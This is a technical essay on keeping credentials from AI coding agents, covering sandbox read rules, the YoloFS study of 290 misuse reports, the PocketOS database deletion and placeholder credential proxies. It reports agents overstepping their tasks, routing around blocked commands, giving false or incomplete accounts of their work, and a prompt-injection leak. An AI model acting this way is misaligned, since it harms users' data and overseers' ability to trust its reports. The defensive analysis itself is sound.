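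Blocking files that people need for their work can also tempt them to remove the protection. One user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, reported in *Sandboxed terminal looses ability to use venv/node_modules (or anything in .gitignore)* that the sandbox blocked access to every file Git ignored, including the project's Python installation. One of the user's workarounds was to disable the ignore file between commits, which exposed the secrets as well as the tools.

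Haugland and colleagues found that agents would repeat a blocked command unchanged. Cursor then changed its harness to name the restriction that caused the failure and, in some cases, to recommend that the agent request wider permissions. Agents recovered much better, but the change also makes asking to leave the sandbox a normal response to a refusal. Cursor reports that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. That figure is from February 2026, when the sandbox allowed most reads, so it is weak evidence of how much strict read rules would disrupt agents.

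Refusing reads by path may also delay commands, though the evidence is mixed. On Linux, finding and covering ignored files is the slowest part of Cursor's sandbox. In *Documentation feedback*, a user with tens of thousands of source files reported that one wildcard in the ignore file made a trivial command take minutes to start. Cursor's staff could not reproduce this, and the user later tested several hundred thousand empty files and found no clear link between wildcards and delay.

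### Blocking a name or blocking a file

Every rule so far identifies a file by its path, but the same path can lead to different files at different times. Zed therefore describes a path as a location where a file might exist. A file can also have several names. A symbolic link is a small file that points to another one, and a hard link is a second name for the same stored data. A rule that compares the requested name with `.env` will miss a request for `notes.txt` if both names lead to the same file.

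Enforcement by the operating system solves part of the problem. In *Names Are Not Objects*, Commey (2026) notes that Seatbelt follows symbolic links before it applies a rule, but cannot recognise a hard link as another name for a protected file. Commey proposes authorising the object, meaning the file itself, and then using only that object. Researchers call this object-bound confinement.

In Commey's prototype, the agent runs in a sandbox that cannot open project files at all. It sends each request to a separate trusted program, the broker, which handles a read in steps:

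1. The broker follows the path to the actual file and notes the identifying number that the operating system gives it.
2. It applies the policy to the file's real location. Likely credentials need a person's approval, and the reviewer sees `.env` even if the agent asked for another name.
3. It opens the file without following any links and compares the identifying number with the one it noted. If they differ, the read fails.

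Commey tested the prototype with 74 scripted attacks on a small Python project. An allowlist of approved tools and commands let 66 succeed, and adding a command sandbox like those in current products reduced that to 56. The prototype let 2 succeed and held 14 for a person to review. The comparison sandbox let commands read any file, which is closer to the defaults of Codex and Cursor than to a carefully written profile, so the 56 successes don't measure how often deny rules fail. When Commey removed the file rules from the sandbox around the programs that the prototype starts, 7 more attacks succeeded, so confining programs to the project folder was not enough to protect the secrets inside it.

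With this protection, the prototype completed only 43 of 46 routine operations and 4 of 7 longer workflows, while both weaker setups completed all of them. One failure involved a Python program reading its environment file, the same conflict that Cursor's user ran into. The routine operations also required 8 approvals. Commey found eight flaws in the prototype while building it, and seven were confusions between names and objects, which suggests the idea is hard to implement correctly. Object-binding also doesn't protect copies, because a secret in the project's history is a different object from the file in the folder.

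This matters just as much to a company that prefers logging, because a log that stores only the requested name will show a harmless `notes.txt` when the agent opened `.env`. Commey's broker records the resolved file before it carries out the operation, and refuses to proceed if it cannot write the record. An allow-and-log policy could use the same mechanism without refusing any reads.

### Why NVIDIA ranks read blocking below egress control

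NVIDIA's security team requires egress control, a block on writes to files outside the workspace, and a block on writes to configuration files anywhere. It only recommends blocking reads.

One reason is that an attacker who tricks an agent into reading a key gains nothing until the key reaches the attacker, and egress control blocks the most direct route. Koda's documentation makes the same argument, calling it "security theater" to block credential reads without blocking network traffic. File rules also miss tokens that reach a model by other routes.

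Writes are also more dangerous than reads because they can defeat the other controls. Some files run automatically, such as the script that runs whenever a new terminal opens, and many configuration files can launch programs outside the sandbox. An agent that can change these files can make code run later without the read rules. All 8 of Commey's attacks that planted such files succeeded against the command sandbox. Read rules therefore need write rules to protect them, which is why Cursor stops the agent from editing the ignore file.

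NVIDIA acknowledges that sandboxes often need some files outside the project to reproduce the developer's setup. It prefers to allow reads of those files only while the sandbox starts and to block them afterwards.

The ranking assumes that the permitted hosts are safe, which is often doubtful. Both attacks that beat Commey's prototype sent a disguised secret to a host on the approved list. Cursor's default list for sandboxed commands includes GitHub, where anyone can open an account. OpenAI cautions that its network rules do not verify that an allowed destination is trustworthy. NVIDIA itself warns that exposed secrets remain a risk even with network controls.

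NVIDIA's guidance also deals mainly with prompt injection and does not cover the risks of inaccurate output from the tools. If an overeager agent finds a production password and uses it on an approved server, it stays within the network boundary, so a read rule may do more than egress control to prevent that failure. The ranking also doesn't suit personal data that a company has no right to send to its model provider. The agent must be able to reach the provider, so egress control permits the transfer, and only a read rule can stop it.

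## YoloFS: 290 reports of file misuse and a test of asking at first access

A deny rule works only if someone predicts which files the agent should not read. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, which instead asks the user when the agent tries to open something new. It is a filesystem, the part of an operating system that stores files and handles every request to open one. Before building it, they collected public reports of agents misusing files to find out how existing safeguards fail.

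### Collecting and labelling the reports

The collection holds 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) are issues on GitHub, where many of these products take bug reports. Another 31 come from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of security flaws. The reports cover 13 harnesses, led by Claude Code (97), Codex (61) and Cursor (37). The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

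They classified 158 reports as incidents, with confirmed harm, and 49 as exploits, in which someone demonstrated a working attack. The other 83 describe weaknesses with no demonstrated impact. The impact figures below cover only the 207 incidents and exploits. The cause figures cover all 290 reports, and one report can have several causes.

The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand to define the categories. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its output and refined the definitions. They don't report how often the agent's labels matched their own, so small differences in category counts mean little.

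### What the agents did

Agents wrongly overwrote files in 44% of the incidents and exploits, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets in 17% (about 35 reports). The harm reached outside the project in 42% of reports, with 15% involving system files, 14% the user's other files and 13% secrets.

The leaks include exposures as well as thefts. In one report, Claude Code displayed three credential files from the user's home directory in the conversation, exposing at least eight tokens and passwords. In another, Codex read an environment file while exploring a project to fix a test. Neither report involves an attacker, but security researchers showed that a web page with hidden instructions could make Google's Antigravity print an environment file and send its contents to an outside address. The 17% therefore measures how often secrets ended up where they should not be, whether or not anyone misused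 them.

Among the reports that show whether the user noticed the harm, 83% of users noticed at once and 10% only later. In the remaining 8%, about 16 cases, the affected user never noticed. Security researchers reported these cases, which typically involve credentials silently sent to an attacker. The 8% probably understates the problem, because a copied key still works for its owner, and someone who never notices a leak cannot report it.

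An agent's own account is a poor substitute for a log. In the reports where the agent's reaction is known, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and 11% gave false accounts, such as invented test results or recovery steps.

### Why the safeguards failed

Zhong and colleagues traced 168 reports partly to the model, 218 partly to the harness and 105 partly to users' approvals. Of the reports traced to the model, 130 involve a wrong action, including 50 in which the agent did more than the user asked, and 56 involve an instruction the model did not follow. In 28 of those 56, the instruction had dropped out of the context when the harness condensed a long session. Only 21 reports involve prompt injection, so most of the failures happened without an attacker.

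Guardrails failed in 147 reports:

| Guardrail failure | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands escaped rules on built-in tools | 77 | A Cursor user found that five of six models tried to read ignored files through the shell |
| Filters judged a command's text, not its effect | 52 | Codex blocked the delete command `rm`, so the agent deleted files with Python |
| The sandbox did not fit the work | 41 | Codex's sandbox on macOS blocked common test programs |

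Some reports count in more than one row. In an earlier version of the study, Zhong and colleagues attributed 65% of all damage to shell commands. Codex and Cursor now enforce their read rules through the operating system, which closes much of that gap.

In the reports, sandboxes both blocked legitimate work and left secrets exposed, a problem that better enforcement does not solve. They blocked test suites, project builds and access to graphics processors, which machine-learning work needs. Repeated offers to rerun failed commands without the sandbox then pushed users to turn it off entirely. In one report of an exposed secret, an agent in Cursor's sandbox printed `.npmrc`, a settings file in the home directory, and so sent the user's login token for a JavaScript package registry to the model. Hiding that file would protect the token, but it could also stop the package installer that uses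 it.

The researchers found the same tension in 130 reports of rigid policies, which were either too loose to prevent harm or too strict for the task. They concluded that nobody can fully specify in advance which files an agent should be able to access, because that depends on the task.

### What the reports cannot show

The collection cannot show how common misuse is, because nobody knows how many reads the agents made without trouble. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit in its catalogue of 487 public records. Its counts depend on who publishes, and people seldom report a control that worked. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, 24% involved real harm, but that share rose to 40% when the ten largest sources were left out.

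The 290 reports have the same weakness. The difference between Claude Code's 97 reports and Cursor's 37 may reflect how many people use each product and where they complain. The share of leaks could be too high or too low, since people rarely file bug reports about unnecessary reads, while security researchers deliberately look for leaks.

The break-even rule needs m, the share of reads that lead to harm, which can't be calculated from the reports because the total number of reads is unknown. Suppose, generously, that the 35 or so leaks were the only ones and that all of them caused harm. The reports would be consistent with either 10 million or a billion reads. With 10 million, m would be about 1 in 286,000, and refusing would be the cheapest policy in the severe example from the first section. With a billion, m would be about 1 in 29 million, and even silently allowing the reads would be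 cheaper than logging them.

The products have also changed since March 2026, when the reports end. Cursor has added a prompt for outside reads, and Claude Code has made auto mode the default on every plan. The reports are still good evidence that a given failure can happen, which is enough reason to test for it.

### Why staging can undo a write but not a read

YoloFS sits between the agent's commands and the computer's ordinary filesystem. Every file request from those commands passes through it, so a rule applies equally to `cat`, a Python script and a build tool. It runs on Linux, and the researchers connected it to Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini.

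YoloFS stages writes. When a command changes a file, YoloFS saves the new version separately and leaves the original unchanged. The agent's later commands read the new version. At the end of the session, the user reviews the changes and either commits them to the real files or discards them. The agent cannot commit its own changes.

YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files changed. If a command did something unexpected, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. The abandoned changes stay in the session's history, so the user can still inspect them and the agent can go back to them.

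YoloFS can undo a staged write by discarding it, because the write exists only in storage that YoloFS controls. But returning to an earlier snapshot cannot retrieve contents that a program has already copied out of a file, so YoloFS has to decide whether to allow a sensitive read before it happens.

### How progressive permission handles a read

The researchers call their method progressive permission, because the user builds up the access rules as the agent works. Take the earlier example of a build in which a malicious package tries to read the user's SSH key:

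1. The package's script asks to open the key file, and YoloFS looks for a rule on that path. If there is none, it uses the rule on the nearest folder above it.
2. The rule has one of five settings. Three of them, `allow`, `read-only` and `write-ask`, let the read through and differ only in how they treat writes. `deny` refuses the read, and `ask` leaves the decision to the user.
3. By default, YoloFS asks about files in the home directory, so it pauses the script and shows the user the file's path, the operation and the name of the program.
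4. The user allows or refuses the read, either once or as a lasting rule. In Zhong and colleagues' demonstration, a lasting refusal for one SSH key creates a rule that denies the whole SSH folder.
5. YoloFS carries out the decision and lets the script continue. If the user doesn't answer in time, it refuses the read.
6. A lasting rule applies from the next request and carries over to later sessions in the same project. The user can change it at any time, but the agent cannot change rules or answer its own prompts.

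A prompt at first access gives the user better information than a prompt about the command. A request to run `cargo build` looks routine, but a prompt at first access would show that a build script is trying to read an SSH key. In 31 of the 290 reports, users had approved actions from prompts that did not make the effect clear.

It is also more selective than Claude Code's single question about all outside reads, and unlike a Codex permission profile, it doesn't require the user to list the needed folders beforehand. A YoloFS user can allow access to one file and keep the rest blocked, whereas rerunning a command outside Codex's or Cursor's sandbox lifts all file restrictions for that command.

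Remembered answers can become wrong when circumstances change. Android phones have similarly applied a user's first answer to an app's permission request to all later requests. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) compared those first answers with what users wanted later. The median rate of privacy violations, meaning access the user would have refused, was 6.6%, and the median rate of lost functionality was 5.0%. A YoloFS rule that allows a whole folder carries the same risk if someone later saves a key there.

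YoloFS does not ask about files inside the project, so an agent can read the project's environment file unless the user adds a rule. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes this as a choice with drawbacks either way, and YoloFS's default favours uninterrupted work over protecting the file.

YoloFS may also miss file access by the agent's built-in tools, because only the commands that the harness starts run inside it. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* warns of the same problem with sandboxes. Running the whole agent inside YoloFS should avoid this, and the earlier version of the study describes that option.

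### The 112 routine tasks

The researchers wanted to know whether YoloFS interrupts users less than existing harnesses without making agents fail. They wrote 112 tasks, each requiring a single operation such as reading, copying or deleting a file. Some files were inside the project, some outside, and some behind a symbolic link that led outside. A test program ran each agent in a simulated terminal and answered every permission prompt with "allow", choosing "don't ask again" where available.

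The researchers ran Claude Code with and without YoloFS, and three other harnesses without it. They counted a user interaction whenever the agent could not continue until the user acted.

| Setup | Tasks completed | Interactions per task, inside project | Outside project | Through a symbolic link | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
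| Codex | 100% | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 1.3 | 2.3 | 4.2 | 2.2 |

Over all 112 tasks, YoloFS cut Claude Code's interactions from about 100 to about 45. Most of the reduction came from files inside the project, where YoloFS never asks. Outside the project, where SSH keys and cloud credentials usually sit, interactions fell only from 1.1 to 0.9 per task. Codex needed as few interactions as YoloFS overall, because it prompted only when a command had to run outside its sandbox. Gemini's low completion rate came mostly from a built-in policy that refused access outside the project.

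The test may understate the benefit of remembered rules. Each task was a single operation, so an answer had little chance to prevent later prompts, whereas in a long session one answer might cover hundreds of reads. However, the Claude Code baseline asked about most shell commands, and Claude Code now starts in auto mode, which asks far less. A comparison with today's default would probably show a smaller reduction in prompts or none.

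The test also does not measure whether asking protects secrets. Only seven of the 112 tasks asked for a plain file read, though copies and some searches also read files. None of the tasks was an attack, and the test program approved every request. The results show how often YoloFS would interrupt a user who approves every request.

The benefit of asking depends on how often people refuse harmful requests. Suppose that answering a prompt costs 20 cents of a user's time and that one answer covers 100 reads. Asking then costs 0.2 cents per read, less than the 1 cent assumed earlier for logging and review. But if users refused harmful reads only as often as Anthropic's testers blocked dangerous commands, 13.6% of the time, asking would prevent about a seventh of the loss. The moderate example assumed that logging averts half of it, so logging would cost less overall whenever more than about 1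 read in 455,000 is harmful. People may answer more carefully when a prompt names a key file than when it shows a command, but the researchers did not test this with people.

### The 11 tasks with hidden damage

The other test measured whether agents would notice and undo harm that a command's name did not reveal. The researchers prepared 11 projects of 10 to 41 lines of code each and asked the agent to run a routine command, such as a code checker, a build or an installer. Each command also deleted or overwrote files it should have left alone. In three tasks the cause was in a readable script. In the other eight it was harder to find, and in three of those it was inside a compiled program whose source code the agent did not have.

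Claude Code with YoloFS noticed the damage and returned to an earlier snapshot in 8 of the 11 tasks, without being told to look for problems. In one, a code checker deleted two files, and the agent reasoned that this was unusual for such a tool. In the other 3 tasks, the agent accepted the damage as a normal result of the command. In one of these, an installer overwrote the project's environment file with production settings. YoloFS had staged the changes, so a user could still have rejected them, but the test did not include user review.

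Without YoloFS, Claude Code and Copilot each let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user in the other one. Gemini let it happen in 9 tasks and failed to run the command in the other 2. Codex's sandbox stopped the command in all 11, and Codex then asked to run it outside the sandbox. The researchers did not count this as a success because the prompt did not mention the hidden damage.

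These results are good evidence that showing an agent the effects of its commands helps it undo bad writes, although 11 small projects are not enough to estimate the success rate reliably. They provide no evidence about secrets, because none of the commands tried to read a credential or send one out.

YoloFS would not stop a secret inside the project from leaking. Suppose a malicious build script reads the project's environment file and posts it to an outside server. YoloFS doesn't ask for permission, because the file is in the project. The script changes no files, so the agent sees nothing unusual after the command and the user finds nothing to reject at the end. YoloFS does not control network traffic, so stopping the transfer would require a separate control on outgoing traffic.

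The read would not appear in the session's record either. YoloFS keeps a journal of staged changes, where it also notes rule changes and reads that it refused or asked about, but not reads that a rule allowed. Each note gives the path, the operation and the outcome, but not the time or the program's name. Discarding a session's changes also clears the journal, so a user who discards them because something went wrong loses the list of secrets the agent asked for.

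A company that prefers logging could fix these gaps fairly easily, because YoloFS already checks every file request. The researchers found that its permission checks added negligible delay to most operations and 4% in the slowest case. If YoloFS also recorded each allowed read and kept the records after a session was discarded, the log would include files opened by scripts, which Claude Code's transcript can miss.

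## PocketOS: a token read in an unrelated file and used to delete a database

Even a complete log of file reads prevents harm only if someone can act on it in time. Nobody could do so at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent there found a credential in a file and used it to delete the production database that PocketOS's customers relied on.

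### The order of events

The founder's account appeared on X the next day. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence:

1. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch.
2. Without asking, it set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the storage area in which PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, keeps a database.
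3. It went looking for a Railway token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent one request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service. The request contained the token, the command `volumeDelete` and the ID of a volume that held production data. Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.
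5. The backups stored on the same volume went with it. The newest backup that PocketOS could still restore was three months old.

Crane writes that the deletion took nine seconds. Neither Crane nor Railway says how long the agent had the token before using it. But an agent looking for a token so that it can delete something needs only one more step once it finds one, so it probably held the token for seconds or, at most, a few minutes.

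### Where Railway's account differs

Railway replied a few days later in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which confirms that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and that Railway's API treated the request like one from any automated script. The two accounts differ on the token, the backups and the recovery.

Crane wrote that every Railway token could do anything, because customers could not limit one by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab answered that narrower tokens existed, and that the one the agent used had the broadest scope because Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Both are partly right, because Railway's *Public API* page lists tokens for a whole account, for one workspace and for one environment of a project, but none for a single kind of operation such as managing domains.

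Crane quoted Railway's documentation, which said that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". According to Abdelwahab, the backups only looked unavailable in the dashboard, and Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters. In *Postgres volume lost* (2026), a customer who had deleted the wrong production volume on 13 April asked for help, and a Railway employee gave an answer closer to Crane's view, that the API call deletes immediately and permanently.

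The accounts of the recovery differ mostly because of timing. When Crane wrote, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover anything. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. Railway says it recovered all of it, but Crane did not say in the announcement whether anything was missing. The deletion still disrupted the rental firms' weekend. Customers arrived on Saturday to collect cars, and the firms had no record of recent bookings. Crane spent the day helping them reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

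Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, so the public record contains little about what happened inside the harness.

### The agent's explanation

Crane asked the agent why it had done this and published the answer as a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether environments shared the volume, and had not read Railway's documentation.

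The agent's answer is not evidence of why it acted, because a model writes such an answer afterward from the text of the conversation, and a question that implies fault invites the model to accept blame. A log of tool calls could confirm that the agent never opened Railway's documentation, but not that it guessed.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline, ran five current models on them, and used code to check for harm. The agent's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash and in 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna. In 164 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent never named the hazard before acting.

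### The same incident under five policies

Neither account names the file that held the token. Crane's description suggests it was an ordinary project file, which would not be on the usual lists of credential locations, such as the SSH folder and environment files.

| Policy | Would the deletion have happened? | What a log would have added |
|---|---|---|
| Deny rule on that file | No, but nobody had a reason to write the rule | The refused read, a sign that the agent was looking for credentials |
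| Prompt before the read | Probably | Who approved the read, and when |
| Allow-and-log | Yes | Which file held the token, and so which token to cancel |
| Automatic check on the later request | Probably not | The blocked command and the reason for the block |
| Token that can only manage domains | No, unless the agent found another token | The request that Railway refused |

Crane says PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do. Anyone who knew enough to write a rule denying access to the file would have removed the token instead. A refusal might also have sent the agent looking elsewhere. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave agents database accounts with limited rights and left an administrator's credential in one of the tables. Agents read and used it in only 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after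 the database had denied them a request. But few agents came across the credential, and Qwen3.5-9B used it in 20 of the 70 trials where it found it. These were small models, so the rates may not apply to Claude Opus 4.6.

**Prompt.** A prompt before the agent read the file would have shown an unremarkable file name to someone who believed the token could only manage domains. A prompt before the deletion request would have been more useful, because the command contained `volumeDelete`. Wang and colleagues tested confirmation with a simulated user who approved only what the task had asked for, and no model caused harm in any of its 27 sessions. Real people are much less reliable. Anthropic's testers blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Crane wants Railway to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete alone, such as a reply to a text message.

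Under allow-and-log, the deletion would still have gone ahead. A log would have helped afterwards, because the token kept working for everything else in the account until someone cancelled it. Railway could not have traced the deletion to the file read, since its records show only a valid request. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which examines how insurers could reconstruct such losses, lists the records that would strengthen the evidence about PocketOS. They include the prompt, the agent's plan, its tool calls, the use of the credential and the state of the backups, all matched to one another. Matched records could also show how long the agent had the token, which neither company has said.

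A classifier like Claude Code's, which blocks searches for usable tokens, could have stopped the agent at either the search or the deletion. The user had asked for neither, and the request contained the deletion in plain text. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of overeager actions in a small test, so a block was likely but not certain. A list of approved hosts would have helped only if it left out Railway, which PocketOS needed to manage its domains.

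### How much time a reviewer has

The allow-and-log replay fails because of the delay between the read and the harm. If someone reviews the log at regular intervals and reads happen at random times, the chance that a review falls between a read and the harm is that delay divided by the interval between reviews, up to 100%.

| Delay between read and harm | Chance that a daily review comes first | Chance that an hourly review comes first |
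|---|---|---|
| 9 seconds | 0.01% | 0.25% |
| 10 minutes | 0.7% | 17% |
| 6 hours | 25% | 100% |
| 48 hours | 100% | 100% |

These figures are upper limits on the share of the loss that review can prevent, because the reviewer must also notice the read and act on it. With a delay of seconds, that share is practically zero. Under the break-even rule, logging then helps only with cleanup and finding out what happened.

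An instant alert would not have changed much. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, which is fast for a person but far too slow here. Other reported cases are just as quick. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* describes an allegation that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. At this speed, an alert can prevent harm only if a program responds to it, for example by suspending the token, which is a form of blocking.

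Railway's main fix gives customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, whether it was made through the dashboard or the API. Previously, only dashboard deletions had a grace period, according to a reply to sungkhum's question about the incident in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* With the new delay, PocketOS could have allowed and logged the same read, and the agent could have made the same mistaken request, but the company would probably have lost little more than the time it took someone to notice.

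Keeping a copy of the data where the agent cannot reach it has a similar effect. Kaya and colleagues compare PocketOS with two other cases in which agents deleted production databases, at SaaStr in 2025 and DataTalks.Club in 2026. In all three, the data was restored from a system that the agent could not touch. They also ran scripted mistakes on four relational databases, and the vendors' minimum recommended backups reversed every loss of protected rows.

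Neither remedy can undo a disclosure, so logging should be most useful where misuse tends to come days after the read, or where someone can still reverse the harm.

### What the token could do

Some critics said PocketOS had given the agent too much access. Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to the Australian Computer Society (ACS). The distinction makes little difference to a policy on reads, because an agent that can open a file has whatever access the credentials in that file provide, whether or not anyone meant it to.

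The token's permissions therefore mattered as much as the agent's ability to read it. If the token had worked only for domains, the agent could still have read it but could not have used it to delete the volume.

Railway answered that a narrower token existed, but this does not fully solve the problem. The token the agent used was for managing the domains of PocketOS's services. If those were the live services, the narrowest suitable Railway token would have been one for the production environment. Railway describes no limit on the operations such a token can perform, so it could probably still have deleted the production volume. A token for the staging environment would have prevented the deletion, but it could not have managed the live services' domains.

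Kaya and colleagues found a similar problem when they gave agents the limited database accounts that vendors recommend, which generally cannot drop tables but can delete rows. These accounts eliminated the loss of original data on Valkey and Kafka but barely reduced it on PostgreSQL, MySQL, OpenSearch and ClickHouse. Much of the remaining loss came from row deletions that the accounts permitted, so narrowing a credential protects data only if it removes the operation that causes the harm.

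A properly limited token also makes the log more useful, because a refused deletion is a clear warning before any damage. However, an alert has to check the response body as well as the status code. Railway's API can return status code 200, which normally means success, for a request it has refused, and put the refusal in the body. A log that keeps only status codes could therefore record the refused deletion as a success.

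Crane had put explicit safety rules in the project's configuration, but the agent still used the token's excess authority to delete the volume. Wang and colleagues tested this kind of safeguard on incidents that their models had already repeated. When the user's message restated the rule, the models still caused harm in 67% to 80% of sessions. Adding a warning after each tool output, naming the hazard and its consequence, worked better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions, and no other model did so in more than 62%. Railway could similarly have warned the agent that the volume held production data and its backups, and required a second request before deleting anything.

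The PocketOS deletion is a fairly typical case. Wang and colleagues catalogued 72 incidents with real-world harm, and 62 of them involved no attacker. The most common causes were an action on the wrong target (23) and a high-impact action that nothing checked or limited (21), and the PocketOS deletion fits both. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping production credentials in an account that the agent cannot use, so that a mistaken read or a late review can't put production at risk.

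## Placeholder credentials: using a secret without reading it

An agent that manages a GitHub project has to log in, so a deny rule on the token would stop the work. A placeholder credential lets the agent log in without reading the token, because a trusted program outside the sandbox swaps the placeholder for the real token on approved requests. A command that prints the credential, or a script that tries to steal it, gets only the placeholder.

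Claude Code offers this as the `mask` mode of its sandbox's credential settings. It works only when the sandbox is on.

### One request through Claude Code's masking

Suppose a developer has masked `GH_TOKEN`, an environment variable that holds a GitHub token, and has approved only `api.github.com` to receive it. The developer then asks the agent to list the project's open issues.

1. The agent runs a command. Inside the sandbox, `GH_TOKEN` contains a placeholder, which Anthropic calls a sentinel. Claude Code creates a new one for each session.
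2. The command builds an ordinary request to GitHub, with the placeholder where the token belongs.
3. The sandbox gives the command no direct route to the internet. The request goes to a proxy, a relay program that Claude Code runs on the same computer but outside the sandbox.
4. The proxy checks that the user allows connections to `api.github.com` and that this credential may go there.
5. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request. GitHub receives a normal login.
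6. GitHub's answer returns through the proxy, and the command prints the issues. The real token never enters the model's context.

If a malicious package sends the variable to some other server, the attacker receives the placeholder, which is useless there.

Step 5 requires the proxy to read the request, but HTTPS encrypts everything between the command and the server, so an ordinary proxy can read little more than the host's name. Claude Code's proxy therefore ends the encrypted connection itself. It presents its own certificate to the command, decrypts the request, replaces the placeholder with the real secret, and opens a second encrypted connection to GitHub. Anthropic still labels this setting experimental. If the user forgets to turn it on, the placeholder reaches GitHub unchanged and the login fails, but the secret doesn't leak.

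A program that calls Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses its secret key to compute a signature over the contents of the request, which AWS checks, but doesn't send the key itself. A command that holds a placeholder computes a wrong signature, and the proxy can't correct it by replacing the secret's placeholder, which isn't in the request. Instead, the proxy recognises the placeholder for the access key's ID, which is sent with the request, and signs the request again with the real values. The user must therefore mask the ID and the secret together. The proxy cannot recompute the signatures on some kinds of request, including streaming uploads and links signed in advance, and by default it rejects them.

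### Masking part of a file

The configuration below masks the variable from the example and also the file where GitHub's command-line program, `gh`, stores its token.

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "network": {
      "allowedDomains": ["api.github.com"],
      "tlsTerminate": {}
    },
    "credentials": {
      "envVars": [
        { "name": "GH_TOKEN", "mode": "mask",
          "injectHosts": ["api.github.com"] }
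      ],
      "files": [
        { "path": "~/.config/gh/hosts.yml", "mode": "mask",
          "extract": "oauth_token:\\s*(\\S+)",
          "onExtractNoMatch": "deny",
          "injectHosts": ["api.github.com"] }
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

`tlsTerminate` lets the proxy decrypt traffic, and `injectHosts` names the hosts that may receive the real value. Without `injectHosts`, the proxy would replace the placeholder with the real token in requests to any allowed domain. These settings must go in the user's settings file or the company's managed settings. Claude Code ignores masks in a project's files, because otherwise a downloaded repository could control where the proxy sends the user's token.

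The `extract` line is a search pattern, and its brackets mark the secret part of the file. On Linux, commands read a copy of the file in which only the token is replaced by a placeholder, so `gh` still finds its other settings. Without a pattern, Claude Code replaces the whole file with one placeholder, which suits a file that contains only a key. Patterns also work on variables, so a user can mask the password inside a database address and leave the rest readable.

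If a pattern matches nothing, Claude Code by default skips the entry and shows a warning, and commands can read the real file. Anthropic intends this default for credentials that may legitimately be absent. It is a poor choice for a file that usually holds a secret, because an update to `gh` that renamed the field would expose the token. The example uses `deny`, which blocks the file instead.

On a Mac, Claude Code blocks credential files instead of making placeholder copies, so programs that log in with those files stop working in the sandbox. Masked variables still work. Programs written in Go, including `gh`, may also fail to verify certificates inside the sandbox. Anthropic suggests running them outside it, where they use the real stored credentials and lose the protection of placeholders.

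Masking doesn't apply to the built-in Read tool, which would open the real `hosts.yml`. A Read deny rule stops that, but it also applies inside the sandbox and may hide the placeholder copy. Testing the combination with a dummy token first would show whether it does. Keeping the token in a variable and deleting the file is simpler.

### Products that attach the credential outside the sandbox

Docker's sandboxes also keep credentials with a proxy on the user's computer. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, the proxy overwrites the login header on requests to the domains listed for each service. It can fetch a secret from a password manager when a request needs one, and by default keeps the secret for 55 minutes. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes a hosted version in which the agent sends a request without credentials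 and a program outside the sandbox adds them.

Docker's experimental option for custom secrets replaces the placeholder anywhere in a request to an approved host, which helps when a service expects its key in the body of the request. But if an agent posted a public comment containing the placeholder, the proxy would insert the real secret and the host would publish it. Overwriting only the login header avoids this. Claude Code's proxy also substitutes values inside the request, so it may carry the same risk.

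Corvic AI, which sells a credential vault, ran one of the few tests of whether such a design hides the secret (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026, *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*). The researchers ran code inside the company's sandbox and looked for the credential. A request to GitHub succeeded although the code supplied no login. The researchers found no credential in the 20 environment variables, at 12 common file locations, or in the responses from three services that send back whatever they receive. All 16 checks gave the expected result.

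A connection to an economic data service failed because the vault put the key in a header and the service expected it in the web address. The failure disclosed nothing, but it shows that someone has to configure each service correctly. The test was small, Corvic was testing its own product, and the researchers did not try redirects or an approved host that an attacker controlled.

### Short-lived tokens from a broker

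A placeholder hides a credential but doesn't change what the credential can do. The hidden token may still work for years and cover a whole account. NVIDIA recommends a credential broker, which replaces that token with a new one for each task or action.

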